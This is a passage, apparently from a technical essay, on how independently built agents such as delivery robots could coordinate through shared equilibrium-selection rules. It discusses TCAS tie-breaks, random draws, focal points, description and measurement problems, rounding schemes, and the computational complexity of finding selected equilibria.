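Civil aviation has used labels to break this kind of tie for decades. TCAS II warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. Two aircraft on a collision course may still collide if both climb, so one has to climb and the other descend, but there is no natural way to decide which does which. Airlines buy the equipment from competing makers, two of which, Bendix-King and Honeywell, built early units to the same public standard. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), aviation authorities have made the international version mandatory worldwide.

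The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the rule in its booklet on version 7.1. Once a second, each aircraft that has chosen a direction sends the other a message restricting it to the opposite direction. Before choosing, a device checks whether it has received such a message. If it has, it complies, except in certain manoeuvres where the aircraft would cross each other's altitude. If it has not, it chooses based on the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. One device usually detects the threat slightly earlier, so its choice determines both directions.

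Occasionally both aircraft detect the threat at the same moment and pick the same direction. The aircraft with the higher Mode S address, a number that identifies its transponder, then reverses its choice. If the situation changes, the aircraft with the lower address may reverse its instruction once, and the other has to reverse too.

TCAS is therefore only partly a precedent for agents that coordinate without communicating. It relies mostly on messages, and even the address rule operates after the aircraft have exchanged their intentions. The FAA cites safety studies in which TCAS cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90 percent, but that figure is for the whole system. TCAS does show that rival makers can build compatible machines around a public, arbitrary tie-break, even if the machines run different software. For example, *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from the United Nations'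 aviation agency, ICAO, introduces a newer system called ACAS X as an alternative that remains fully interoperable with TCAS.

The fixed order has created a safety problem. European investigators found that TCAS could respond badly when one crew ignored its instruction, because the device in the other aircraft might not reverse its own instruction in time. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) notes that one proposed repair could help in only half of the cases it was meant for, because the aircraft with the lower address controlled the choice of direction, whichever crew ignored its instruction. Engineers had to devise a broader repair.

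Identifiers also need an issuer, because firms that named their own agents would choose names near the favoured end of the list, and an agent with several names could present whichever was best. An order fixed in advance can also assign roles badly. *Position* accepts that identifiers solve the static problem but notes that the best assignment may depend on facts that no single agent can see. For example, the higher-ranked vehicle may be in no hurry while the other is carrying blood to a hospital.

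### A shared random draw

Agents in a symmetric game can also randomise jointly. If both agents in the battle of the sexes see the same coin toss, they can go to A on heads and to B on tails. Each gets 3 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 2, compared with 0.75 from the mixed equilibrium. Neither gains by deviating from this plan, because an agent gets nothing if it goes to a different place from its partner. The plan is consistent with the symmetry of the game because it treats the two agents alike. In the tunnel, a toss to decide who goes first gives each vehicle an average of 0 and prevents every crash.

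A coin still requires the agents to agree that heads stands for A. They can avoid this by using the draw to rank themselves. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) studies a game in which two identical agents succeed only by choosing different actions. If they run the same deterministic program on the same observation, they choose the same action and fail every time. Its remedy is for each agent to generate a string of random bits and send it to the others once. Any fixed order of strings then ranks the agents. With 32 bits, two agents draw the same string about once in four billion meetings. The strings serve as identifiers for that one encounter, so the agents don't need a registry.

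The agents still need a working connection and honest draws. An agent that always sends the highest possible string will always win. Developers can prevent this by having each agent add one more random bit. If the two extra bits match, the higher string wins, and if they differ, the lower one does. Each agent first sends a cryptographic commitment, a scrambled version of its string and extra bit that fixes them without revealing them. It sends the originals only after both commitments have arrived. An agent that picks its own extra bit at random then has an even chance of winning, whatever the other one sends. Even then, an agent that sees it has lost could pretend that the connection failed.

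### Context and salience

People often break ties without any formal device. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two people who had lost each other in New York should go to meet. Meeting at any street corner has the same payoff, but some places stand out. Schelling called such solutions focal points. They rely on information that Harsanyi and Selten deliberately excluded.

Later theorists tried to put this information back systematically. Robert Sugden modelled each player as seeing the options under labels, and looked for the rule of choice that would serve the players best if they all used it. *Hidden symmetries and focal points* (Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, 2013) represents the context, or frame, by the symmetries that remain once the players take it into account. If one of the three better colours in the earlier example were printed in bold, it would no longer be interchangeable with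 the other two. A focal point is then a solution that respects the remaining symmetries and is selected by a general norm, one that isn't specific to that game. This is very close to a shared selection rule that takes a richer description of the game as its input.

The richer description helps in two ways, which *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes mathematically. In some games, it leaves only one equilibrium without a symmetric counterpart, and a label-free rule can select that equilibrium, as it selected red. In others, several equilibria stand out, and the players also need to share a view of which stands out most. For example, when asked to name a number between 1 and 100, one agent may find 1 the obvious choice and another may find 50.

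That common opinion is hard to write into a standard. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) consider it well established that people coordinate on focal points, but not how they do so. Focal points may also become less effective when interests diverge, as they often will between agents from rival firms. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), cited by Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, report that even minute differences between the players' payoffs may cause large coordination failures.

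Salience can even work against coordination, because many tasks require agents to do different things. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes identical language-model agents in a simulated kitchen that all went to the same cooking station, so nobody prepared the ingredients it needed. Trying to predict their partners did not reliably solve the problem, since an agent unsure of what it will do is just as unsure of what an identical agent will do. In the paper's method, agents divide the work using features of the scene, such as who is closer to what. This breaks ties well when the scene is asymmetric, but not when, for example, two vehicles are equally far from a tunnel.

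### Who gives way

A fixed order always favours the same side. If the rule ranks one firm's agents above another's in the battle of the sexes, the first firm earns 300 over a hundred meetings and the second earns 100. The second firm still has a reason to accept the rule, because it would earn only 75 in the mixed equilibrium. In the tunnel, the lower-ranked side has no such reason, because a vehicle that always waits loses 1 per meeting, ten times its average loss when both vehicles randomise. On these payoffs, its owner would rather risk a crash.

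Aircraft have less at stake, since climbing and descending are about equally good ways to avoid a collision. But the order is not neutral, because countries receive their Mode S addresses in blocks, and aircraft registered in some countries almost always have to reverse when they meet aircraft from certain others. Airlines can accept this because such ties are rare and reversing is a minor inconvenience. Delivery firms would be less willing to accept a rule that made their vehicles wait at every tunnel.

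When the same agents meet repeatedly, they can take turns in the better role. *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2012) analyses players who start out indistinguishable and randomise until they happen to choose different roles. From then on, they can use their history as a label to tell them apart. How long this takes depends partly on what they will do afterwards. If the first agent to get its favourite place in the battle of the sexes keeps it for good, both have a strong reason to hold out. In equilibrium, holding out must earn no more than giving way, and an agent that gives way earns nothing until the two separate and 1 per meeting afterwards. Both therefore average less than 1 per meeting, however patient they are. If they will take turns anyway, neither gains much by holding out, so they separate quickly and average nearly 2, which makes equal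 treatment the efficient arrangement too. In the laboratory experiments by Kuzmics and colleagues, groups of two and three people almost always ended up rotating the roles and earning nearly equal amounts.

Agents that meet only once can't take turns with each other, but a standard can rotate priority across their meetings with different agents, for example by reversing the order of identifiers on alternate days. Every firm's vehicles would then go first about half the time without exchanging random numbers, if the two clocks at the tunnel show the same date.

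## Whether the agents describe the same game

A shared rule makes the agents' choices match only if both agents apply it to the same game. To model an encounter in a corridor as a game, each developer has to decide which actions count as separate options and what payoff each outcome brings. Two developers can differ on either point, and a small difference can change which equilibrium the rule selects.

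### Listing an option twice

In one of van Damme's examples, the first agent can stay out, enter on the left or enter on the right. If it enters, it wants to be on the same side as the second agent, but the second agent wants them to be on opposite sides.

| | Second agent: left | Second agent: right |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: stay out | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First agent: enter left | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
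| First agent: enter right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The first agent should stay out, because entering never gives it a payoff above 1. The second agent's choice then matters only if the first enters by mistake. The Harsanyi–Selten rule gives every listed action the same small error probability ε, so mistaken entries on the left and right are equally likely and the second agent randomises evenly. If a developer lists entering on the left twice, as "left, slowly" and "left, quickly", with identical payoffs, mistaken entries on the left have probability 2ε, against ε on the right, so the second agent chooses right under the rule. If the developer instead lists entering on the right twice, the second agent chooses left.

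No harm follows in this game as long as the first agent stays out, but in the battle of the sexes the same mechanism can keep the agents apart. The two pure equilibria tie exactly, so even a slight change can break the tie. Suppose the first agent can reach A on foot or by tram, with the same payoffs either way, and its developer lists these as two actions. If each action has an error probability of 1 percent, the first agent ends up at A in 2 percent of the cases where it means to go to B, but at B in only 1 percent of the cases where it means to go to A. The product of deviation losses is then 2.70 at A and 2.66 at B, so A risk-dominates B. The gap narrows as the error probability shrinks, but the product at A stays larger, so the rule selects A. If the developer lists two routes to B instead, the rule selects B. If the first agent's software lists two routes to A, while the second agent's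 software lists two routes to B for the first agent, the first agent goes to A and the second to B every time.

The 1988 procedure merges identical actions only after it assigns the errors. A standard could merge them first, which would fix both examples. A developer who ran only the tracing procedure, starting from equal odds, would need this fix even more. In the crate game, listing three ways of gripping the crate as separate actions raises the starting probability of going to the crate from ½ to ¾, above the critical ⅔, so both robots switch from the parcels to the crate.

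### Invariance against uniqueness

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) argue in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* that a solution should be invariant, meaning that equivalent descriptions of a game get the same solution. An action is redundant if some mixture of the player's other actions gives everyone the same payoffs, and adding or deleting redundant actions should not change the solution. Merging identical actions would not meet this standard, because an action can be redundant without being identical to another. Govindan and Wilson (2004), in *Axiomatic Justification of Stable Equilibria*, call invariance the orthodox view, since it follows from the principle that rational behaviour should be "immune to presentation effects".

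Invariance can determine which equilibrium the agents should play. Suppose again that the first agent can take a sure payoff of 2 or go on to play the battle of the sexes. A developer adds a third action to the second stage, a lottery that gives the agent the sure 2 with probability ¾ and otherwise sends it to A. The lottery is redundant, because the agent could have randomised in the same way at the start. But it is worth at least 1.5 to the first agent whatever the second does, while going to B is worth at most 1. A rational first agent that plays on will therefore never go to B, so the second should go to A, and the first gets 3 by playing on. If equivalent descriptions must have the same solution, this must also be the solution without the lottery. The same reasoning leads to B if the second agent has the option of the sure 2 instead.

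The Harsanyi–Selten rule solves the second stage on its own, so it gives neither answer and has the first agent take the guaranteed payoff of 2. No theory can satisfy invariance, solve games backwards from the last stage, and also assign the battle of the sexes the same solution in every context.

In the staying-out game, redundant lotteries can produce a range of answers. If the lottery is to stay out with probability 0.2 and otherwise enter on the left, the second agent's only sensible strategy is to play left one time in three, but if that probability is 0.4, it is to play left one time in eight. Van Damme concludes that an invariant solution has to include every equilibrium strategy of the second agent.

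Kohlberg and Mertens accept this and let a solution be a set of equilibria. They prove that every game has at least one set that meets their conditions, and that in almost all games each such set contains a single equilibrium. They call the departure from single equilibria "relatively minor", but two robots in a corridor can't use their conditions alone to choose a side, because "both left" and "both right" each meet them.

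The right view depends on what the list of actions represents. If walking and taking the tram are separate actions that a machine can choose by mistake, having two routes to A makes accidental arrivals there more likely, and a theory of mistakes should count both routes. If the list is just one developer's way of describing the game, the number of routes listed shouldn't matter. A standard needs a single answer, so it has to adopt Harsanyi and Selten's view and then settle the description by other means.

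The standard could prescribe a canonical form, a single way of writing any game down. It might tell developers to delete redundant actions, put the rest in a fixed order and express each agent's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. This would deal with exact duplicates. But if the tram is a second slower than walking, the two routes are no longer duplicates, and the slower one still has its own chance of being chosen by mistake. The standard could merge actions whose payoffs differ by less than 0.01, but one developer might measure a difference of 0.009 and merge them while another measures 0.011 and keeps them separate. A canonical form also can't restore an option that one developer never thought of.

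### Why every rule has to jump

Even when two agents list the same actions, they will rarely have exactly the same payoffs. One might hope that a good rule would respond to a tiny difference in payoffs with a tiny difference in strategies. No selection rule can do this in every game. The crate game shows why, if the value of carrying parcels becomes a variable *x*:

| | Second robot: crate | Second robot: parcels |
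|---|---|---|
| First robot: crate | 4, 4 | 0, *x* + 1 |
| First robot: parcels | *x* + 1, 0 | *x*, *x* |

The earlier version had *x* = 2. When *x* is below 0, going to the crate is better whatever the partner does, so "both crate" is the only equilibrium and every selection rule must choose it. When *x* is above 3, carrying parcels is always better, so every rule must choose "both parcels", again the only equilibrium. A rule cannot move gradually from one to the other through the mixed equilibrium, in which each robot goes to the crate with probability *x*/3, because that probability rises with *x* and it would have to fall. The rule must therefore jump somewhere between 0 and 3.

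The value of *x* at which robots switch from the crate to the parcels depends on the rule. The deviation losses are 3 − *x* at the crate and *x* at the parcels, so risk dominance switches at 1.5. Payoff dominance selects the crate until that equilibrium disappears at 3. Whatever the rule, two robots whose readings fall on opposite sides of its switching point are certain to miscoordinate. Under risk dominance, if one robot reads 1.49 and its partner reads 1.51, the first goes to the crate and gets nothing while the second carries parcels.

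*How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?* (Pauly, 2009) shows that the difficulty arises even when a single player chooses the better of two actions. A program that receives increasingly precise measurements of two payoffs can never confirm that the payoffs are equal, so no program can pick a best action in every case. A lone agent that chooses a route worth 3.00 over one worth 3.01 loses only 0.01, but agents that need to match can lose the whole payoff through the same error.

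Such failures are rare if payoffs vary widely. Suppose that *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 4, and that each robot's reading is off by a random amount of up to 0.01 in either direction. The switch then falls between the two readings in about one meeting in 750. But some games lie exactly on a switch, as the battle of the sexes does when the second agent's payoff at B is exactly 3. An agent that reads 2.99 selects A, and one that reads 3.01 selects B. If each agent is equally likely to read high or low, they select different equilibria half the time.

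This is better than the mixed equilibrium, which fails in 5/8 of meetings, but the agents would have little reason to follow the rule. If the first agent's reading selects B, it knows that its partner is equally likely to be at A or B, so it expects 1.5 from going to A and 0.5 from going to B.

A shared ranking of the agents can settle the tie in this game, but it helps only if developers apply it broadly. If the ranking applies only when the products are exactly equal, an agent that reads the payoff as 3.01 instead of 3 won't use it. A rule that always favours the higher-ranked agent when the two prefer different equilibria gives the same result just above and just below 3, because small changes in the payoffs don't change which equilibrium each agent prefers.

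### Agents that know their readings are noisy

Measurement errors also affect which rule self-interested agents will follow. Suppose the two robots use payoff dominance, so that they go to the crate whenever they read *x* as below 3, and both know that their readings are slightly off. A robot that reads exactly 3 thinks its partner is equally likely to have read more or less. It expects 4 × ½ = 2 from the crate and 3 + ½ = 3.5 from parcels, so parcels are clearly better. The same is true for readings slightly below 3. Its partner can work this out and will also switch to parcels at a lower reading, which makes the crate riskier still. The switching point keeps falling until it reaches 1.5, where both options are worth 2. If the switching point starts below 1.5, similar reasoning pushes it up.

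Economists call this kind of model a global game. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) proves that, in games with two players and two actions each, this reasoning leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero. Developers choosing between the two versions of Harsanyi's theory therefore have another reason to prefer the later one. If the rule were payoff dominance, agents that reason this way would abandon it whenever *x* lies between 1.5 and 3, even if their errors were tiny.

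This reasoning takes many rounds, however. With errors of at most 0.01, the two readings never differ by more than 0.02, so each round lowers the switching point by less than that. Lowering it from 3 to 1.5 takes more than 75 rounds, and an agent that stops after five will still go to the crate at 2.8. Agents programmed to follow the standard without second-guessing it would not start this reasoning.

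Global games give no universal rule either. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2001), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the result to games with any number of players and actions in which each player wants to choose a higher action when others do. A single set of strategies still survives as the noise vanishes, but which one survives may depend on the exact distribution of the noise. A standard built on this approach would also have to specify that distribution, and firms with different sensors would have to agree on it.

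### Rounding the payoffs

The obvious fix is for both agents to round their payoff readings. If they round to one decimal place, 2.99 and 3.01 both become 3.0, which restores the exact tie in the battle of the sexes, and the agents can break it with a shared ranking. This works well when true payoffs tend to be round numbers, as they often are when a designer sets them. But readings of 1.549 and 1.551 become 1.5 and 1.6, so the agents can still disagree when their readings fall on either side of a rounding boundary.

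The more payoffs a game has, the more likely the agents are to round at least one of them differently. A game in which two players have ten actions each has 100 outcomes and 200 payoffs. If each payoff has a 0.1 percent chance of being rounded differently by the two agents, independently of the others, the probability that all 200 agree is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent. The inputs differ in the other 18 percent of meetings. Many of those differences will leave the selected equilibrium unchanged, so they cause failures in at most 18 percent of meetings.

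More elaborate fixed rounding schemes can reduce the number of different games that small errors might produce, but never to one. In a simple grid over 200 payoffs, 2²⁰⁰ boxes meet at every corner, so tiny errors near a corner can produce any of 2²⁰⁰ rounded games. *Geometry of Rounding* (2022) describes a scheme in which nearby inputs fall into at most *d* + 1 boxes, where *d* is the number of payoffs, or 201 boxes in this case. *Geometry of Rounding* (2023), a later paper with the same main title, proves that if each box has volume at most 1 and every payoff can be off by ε, some inputs lie within reach of at least (1 + 2ε)^*d* boxes. With 200 payoffs and errors of 0.01, that is at least 53 boxes.

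Agents can set the boundaries with shared random numbers instead of fixing them. In *Reproducibility in Learning*, Pitassi and colleagues (2022) introduced learning algorithms that, with high probability, return exactly the same output on two different samples from the same source, provided both runs use the same random numbers. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) describes the basic step, which is to divide the number line into equal intervals, shift them all by a shared random offset, and replace each estimate with the midpoint of its interval. Two estimates a distance *d* apart land in different intervals with probability *d*/*w*, where *w* is the interval width. A standards body could publish a new offset every day for agents to use.

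The random offset makes failures less common in games that lie on a switch, but more common in some games nearby. Suppose robots use risk dominance, with readings 0.01 apart and intervals 0.1 wide. At *x* = 1.5, their readings are 1.495 and 1.505, so without rounding they always fail. With rounding and a random offset, they fail on one day in ten. Robots at *x* = 1.53, which never failed without rounding, now fail on one day in ten too. If all values of *x* are equally common, the overall failure rate doesn't change, because for any given offset the rule still switches actions exactly once. Random offsets are therefore most useful when many real games cluster near a switch, as symmetric ones do.

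Narrower intervals require more precise estimates, while wider ones distort the game. At an equilibrium of the rounded game, an agent may be able to gain up to *w* by deviating in the real one. With intervals 0.1 wide, a 0.1 percent chance of disagreement requires estimates that typically lie within 0.0001 of each other. If the agents estimate payoffs by repeated trials, each of which gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, each agent needs about 32 million trials per payoff. *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general pattern, in which the number of samples grows with 1/(ε²ρ²), where ε is the tolerated error and ρ the probability of disagreement. Cutting the chance of different inputs from 18 percent to 1 percent would mean making ρ for each payoff twenty times smaller, which would take 400 times as many samples. *From Generative to Episodic* (2025) uses a method that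 rounds all the estimates jointly, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of estimates.

Ordinary accuracy guarantees do not ensure that two agents select the same equilibrium. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) gives sampling methods that estimate payoffs from a simulator and, with high probability, approximate the game's equilibria accurately. Two agents could both meet that standard, produce nearly identical lists of equilibria, and still select different ones.

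The guarantees for replicable algorithms also assume that both runs sample from the same source. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) extends these guarantees to agents that learn by trial and error. It requires two runs to choose the same strategy in every round with probability at least 1 − ρ, but assumes that they face the same problem and share their random numbers. If one firm's sensor always reads 0.05 too high, its agent and another firm's agent are sampling from different sources, and more measurements will not remove the difference between their estimates.

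### Who writes down the game

Research on zero-shot coordination usually avoids these difficulties by assuming that the game is common knowledge. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for trained agents, this means assuming every developer has an identical copy of the simulator. That is reasonable for Hanabi, which has a rule book, but much less so for the paper's example of robots from several manufacturers searching an area after an earthquake, each with its own sensors and interpretation of the scene.

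They therefore let each agent see its own inaccurate version of the game. The agents share only the probability of each game they might face and a noise model, which gives the probability of each kind of error. Mathematically, this turns the problem back into an ordinary one, a larger game in which the real game is a hidden fact and each agent's description is private information about it. The agents must still share an input, but that input is now the larger game. Developers no longer need to agree on the value of each outcome, but they need some agreement about how wrong their agents are likely to be.

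In the simplest test game, two agents each pull one of three levers. If they pull the same lever, both get its reward. Otherwise they lose 2. The true rewards average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and each agent sees them with random errors. Agents trained only with their own partners generally coordinated poorly with others. Agents trained on noisy descriptions did well when both had the expected level of noise. When one agent's description was less noisy than the other's, they did only as well as if both had the noisier one.

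Training with many different noise levels solved this in a 16-round version in which each agent could see the other's last move. A pair in which one agent saw the rewards perfectly and the other saw them very poorly did about as well as a pair with perfect information, because the poorly informed agent could learn from what the other did. In the one-round version, the extra training made little difference, since the agents had no chance to learn from each other. It also helped little when only one agent had received it.

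When measurement errors are large, two agents choosing between two levers can earn more by ignoring their measurements. Suppose the errors are as large as the real variation in rewards, with a standard deviation of 2. With perfect information, both agents would pull the better lever and earn about 6.1 on average. If each pulls the lever that looks better to it, they match two-thirds of the time and average about 3.5. If both always pull the left lever, they average 5. As long as the rewards are positive, both agents pulling the same lever is an equilibrium for either lever, so the rule doesn't have to switch levers as the measurements change. A standard could therefore rely on shared labels, such as "left", when measurements are poor.

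A third party could also write the game down for the agents. For example, a building operator could publish one payoff table for each corridor, which every robot would copy exactly. The robots' inputs would then be identical without rounding, and the operator could decide which actions count as separate. But the published payoffs would not be the robots' own. The table might give both robots 1 for passing even when one is carrying frozen food and the other is empty. An agent has less reason to follow the result the further the table's payoffs are from its own.

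The rule needs both agents' payoffs, but an agent that writes its own description knows its own payoffs far better than its partner's. In the battle of the sexes, the error is likely to exceed 0.01 when the first agent has to guess what B is worth to a rival firm's customer. The agents could exchange descriptions if they can communicate, though an agent might then misstate its payoffs to get an equilibrium it prefers.

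Where there is no operator and no connection, a standard could list a few situations, such as "two vehicles, one passage", and fix the options and payoffs for each. The agents would then need to agree only on which situation they are in. They would have far less to disagree about, but one vehicle may still classify a blocked lane as a passage while another classifies it as a junction.

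## The cost of computing the selected equilibrium

A robot can solve the corridor game with a few multiplications, but in larger games it is much harder to ensure that every agent can compute the answer. Suppose two agents each pull one of ten levers, see which lever the other pulled, and pull again. A plan names a first lever, plus a second lever for each of the ten the partner might have pulled, so each agent has 10 × 10¹⁰ = 10¹¹ plans. (Game theorists call these reduced strategies, because they leave out what the agent would do after pulling a first lever other than the planned one.) The payoff table has 10²² cells. A computer reading a billion cells a second would take more than 300,000 years to read it once.

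Describing the game more compactly reduces the computation. The game has only 10,000 possible courses of play, and Herings and Peeters describe methods that work with each agent's possible sequences of choices instead of its complete plans. Each agent has about a thousand such sequences here. The Harsanyi–Selten rule also allows each second round to be solved as a separate ten-by-ten game. This doesn't work if each agent gets only a rough idea of what the other did in the first round. Some games also remain hard to solve even when described compactly.

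### Finding any equilibrium

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if it can be solved in "polynomial time", meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. No known method finds an equilibrium of every game this quickly, and the theory of a class of problems called PPAD suggests why.

Herings and Peeters illustrate the idea with a haunted house. Every room has at most two doors, the house has one entrance, and a ghost prevents the visitor from turning back. The visitor must eventually reach a room with only one door, because returning to a room already visited would require a third door there. Now suppose that each room's name is a string of 100 zeros and ones, which allows about 10³⁰ rooms. Two short programs compute the next and the previous room from any name. Walking to the end could take about 10³⁰ steps, but if somebody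 names a room, the visitor can quickly check whether it is a dead end by running both programs.

PPAD is the class of problems that translate into finding any dead end in such a house. The dead end need not be the one the visitor would reach from the entrance, since the house may contain other passages. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved in 2006 that this holds even for two-player games.

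The better-known label "NP-complete" does not fit the problem of finding an equilibrium. NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as puzzles, and a puzzle may have no solution, whereas every game has an equilibrium. Goldberg (2011) explains in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* that if finding equilibria were NP-complete, an equilibrium of a suitable game could serve as a short proof that a puzzle has no solution. Complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist. Goldberg concedes that PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness, partly because researchers had found only a handful of PPAD-complete problems, compared with thousands of NP-complete ones.

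An equilibrium is harder to find when it must meet extra conditions. Finding one that gives the players at least a certain payoff is NP-complete, so even the simple rule of choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff can be intractable to apply.

### Finding the selected equilibrium

The tracing procedure has to find the end of one particular path. This task is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Christos Papadimitriou showed in 1994 that finding the end of the path from a given starting point is PSPACE-complete.

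To see why, imagine a computer with limited memory carrying out a long calculation. Each room represents a complete snapshot of its memory. One program computes the next snapshot and the other computes the previous one, which is possible if the computer keeps enough of a record to run backwards. The last room on the path contains the result. Anyone who could find that room quickly could get the result of any such calculation without carrying it out. Finding a different dead end wouldn't help, because that room would contain no information about this calculation.

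Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved that finding the equilibrium selected by the linear tracing procedure is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. They start from a problem already known to be PSPACE-complete, which is to find the other end of a path that begins at a given node in an exponentially large graph, and convert any instance of it into a game in four steps.

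1. They draw the path from the entrance as a thin tube winding through a cube, starting at one corner. Tiny cells fill the cube, and each pushes any point inside it in one of four directions. The pushes cancel out only where a tube ends.
2. They build a game whose players behave like the parts of a calculator. Three players' probabilities serve as the coordinates of a point in the cube, and other players compute the push at that point. The game is in equilibrium only where the pushes cancel. A known technique then replaces all these players with two, who have many actions each.
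3. They add a switch. When it is off, the tube vanishes except at the corner, which leaves a single equilibrium there. When it is on, the whole tube is present.
4. They let the tracing parameter *t* control the switch. A bonus keeps the switch off at first, and the bonus fades as *t* approaches 1.

The equilibrium must move continuously as the switch turns. It cannot leave the tube, because the pushes outside are the same whether the switch is on or off, and they never cancel. It therefore slides along the tube to the far end, so anyone who knows the final equilibrium can identify the last room on the path.

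A solver also cannot simply raise *t* from 0 to 1, because in some of these games *t* has to go up and down exponentially many times along the way. Replacing the tracing procedure with the Lemke–Howson algorithm, the classic method for two-player games, and fixing its starting action would not avoid the difficulty. Goldberg and colleagues proved that finding any of the equilibria that this algorithm can reach is also PSPACE-complete.

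These are worst-case results. Unless PSPACE problems are much easier than complexity theorists believe, no method is fast on every game. But the proofs use games constructed to simulate a computer, and two delivery robots are unlikely to face one.

The proof also covers only one component of the 1988 rule, the tracing procedure. Its basic version starts with a game in which each player's first action yields a payoff of 1 and every other action yields 0, whatever the partner does. To cover a prior that gives every action equal probability, Goldberg and colleagues give each player an extra action that always yields −10. No player would use this action, but including it in the prior changes the partner's starting plan. The 1988 rule deletes such actions before it sets the prior, so the proof does not show that the complete rule is as hard. The complete rule may still be no easier, since it can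 run the tracing procedure many times and must also find the primitive formations.

### Answers that other agents cannot check

An agent can easily check whether a proposed pair of strategies is an equilibrium. In a game with 100 actions per player, it computes what each player's actions would earn against the other's strategy, which takes 20,000 multiplications in total. If neither player uses an action that earns less than another available action, the pair is an equilibrium.

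An agent can quickly check whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium, but nobody knows a comparably quick test for whether it is the one that the tracing procedure selects. The agent may have to follow the procedure's whole path to find out. If there were always a short proof that an equilibrium was the selected one, PSPACE would equal NP, which complexity theorists consider unlikely.

This limits how agents can share the work. Suppose a small delivery robot asks a rival firm's vehicle, which has more computing power, to solve a large game. The vehicle can reply with whichever equilibrium suits its owner best. The robot can confirm that neither side would gain by deviating, but it would have to solve the game itself to tell whether the rule selects that equilibrium. The vehicle could attach a short cryptographic proof that a particular program produced its answer, but making such a proof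 takes much longer than running the program, and both agents must already have agreed on the program.

### Why approximation can break agreement

Engineers often accept approximate answers to hard problems. In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, every action a player uses earns within ε of that player's best action. But small errors in the calculation, like small errors in the payoffs, can lead two agents to different equilibria.

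The crate game shows how this can happen. Suppose the prior gives the first robot a probability of 0.5 of going to the crate and the second 0.99. At *t* = 0, the first robot plans to go to the crate and the second plans to carry parcels. The first switches to parcels at *t* = 0.327, before the second would have switched to the crate at *t* = 0.333, so both end up carrying parcels. A solver that raises *t* in steps of 0.01 correctly finds this outcome.

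A solver with coarser steps of 0.05 goes straight from 0.30 to 0.35, where both robots have a reason to switch. If it updates the second robot first, that robot switches to the crate, the first then has no reason to leave, and the solver returns "both crate". This is an exact equilibrium, so checking it would not reveal a problem. But a robot using the coarse solver would go to the crate while its partner, using the fine one, carried parcels. Goldberg and colleagues outline a proof that tracing remains PSPACE-complete even when the tolerated error is fairly large, so a looser tolerance does not make the problem easy in general.

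With two players, each step amounts to solving linear equations, so if the payoffs are fractions, a solver can avoid approximation by using exact fractions throughout. It still needs a rule for ties. Herings and Peeters describe one that always determines the next step, but it depends on the order of the actions, so developers who list them differently may get different answers.

With three or more players, the equations are no longer linear and the equilibrium probabilities may be irrational, so solvers follow the path approximately. Some divide the space of strategies into small pieces and replace the curved path with straight segments. Others repeatedly take a short step in the path's current direction and then correct the error. If there is only one path, the straight segments approach it as the pieces shrink, but a developer cannot generally tell in advance how small the pieces must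 be.

Even the order of additions can matter. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 equals either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. Near a tie, a difference that small can make two solvers follow different branches. Firms that write their own solvers for games with many players would therefore have to agree not only on the mathematical definition of the answer but also on step sizes, number formats and the order of operations.

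### Solving small games in practice

Everyday games may be much easier to solve than the worst case. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) applied a modified Harsanyi–Selten procedure to a large sample of games. Its goal was to predict how people would play, and it used the selected equilibria as a benchmark for language models that simulate human players.

In each game, two players each choose a whole number from the same range, which contains between 6 and 21 numbers. Each player receives points for their own number and may get a bonus that depends on both numbers. In one game, for example, both players get an extra 10 points if their numbers differ by exactly 6. Manning and Horton defined 883,320 games by varying the range, the points and the bonus, and drew 1,500 of them at random.

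Open-source software first listed the equilibria of each game. One game had 10,051 symmetric equilibria, in which both players use the same strategy. The selection procedure then returned a single equilibrium in 1,487 of the 1,500 games, though 467 of those had only one symmetric equilibrium to choose from. Of the selected equilibria, 59 percent were in pure strategies. The other 13 games contained ties or similar irregularities that stopped the program from reaching an answer.

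A failure rate below 1 percent is encouraging, but Manning and Horton simplified the rule. Their program discards equilibria that are worse for both players, keeps only symmetric ones, and compares the rest by an index of risk. The index is zero for every pure equilibrium, so it cannot separate two pure equilibria that survive the earlier steps, and the program keeps whichever is listed first. This is harmless when one team makes predictions with one program, but two firms whose solvers list the equilibria in different orders could select different ones.

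Listing every equilibrium also becomes impractical as games grow. Herings and Peeters consider it infeasible in reasonable time even for moderately sized games. Path-following solvers find one equilibrium without listing the others, but their running time depends on the length of the path they follow, which can vary greatly between games of the same size.

A limit on the number of steps would work better than a three-second limit, which only faster processors might meet. If the standard required every agent to stop after 10,000 steps and use the same fallback, two agents running the same algorithm would either both finish or both stop early, whatever their hardware. The standard would then have to prescribe the algorithm as well as the answer, and exclude games for which the slowest approved processor could not complete 10,000 steps in time.

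### Cheaper rules

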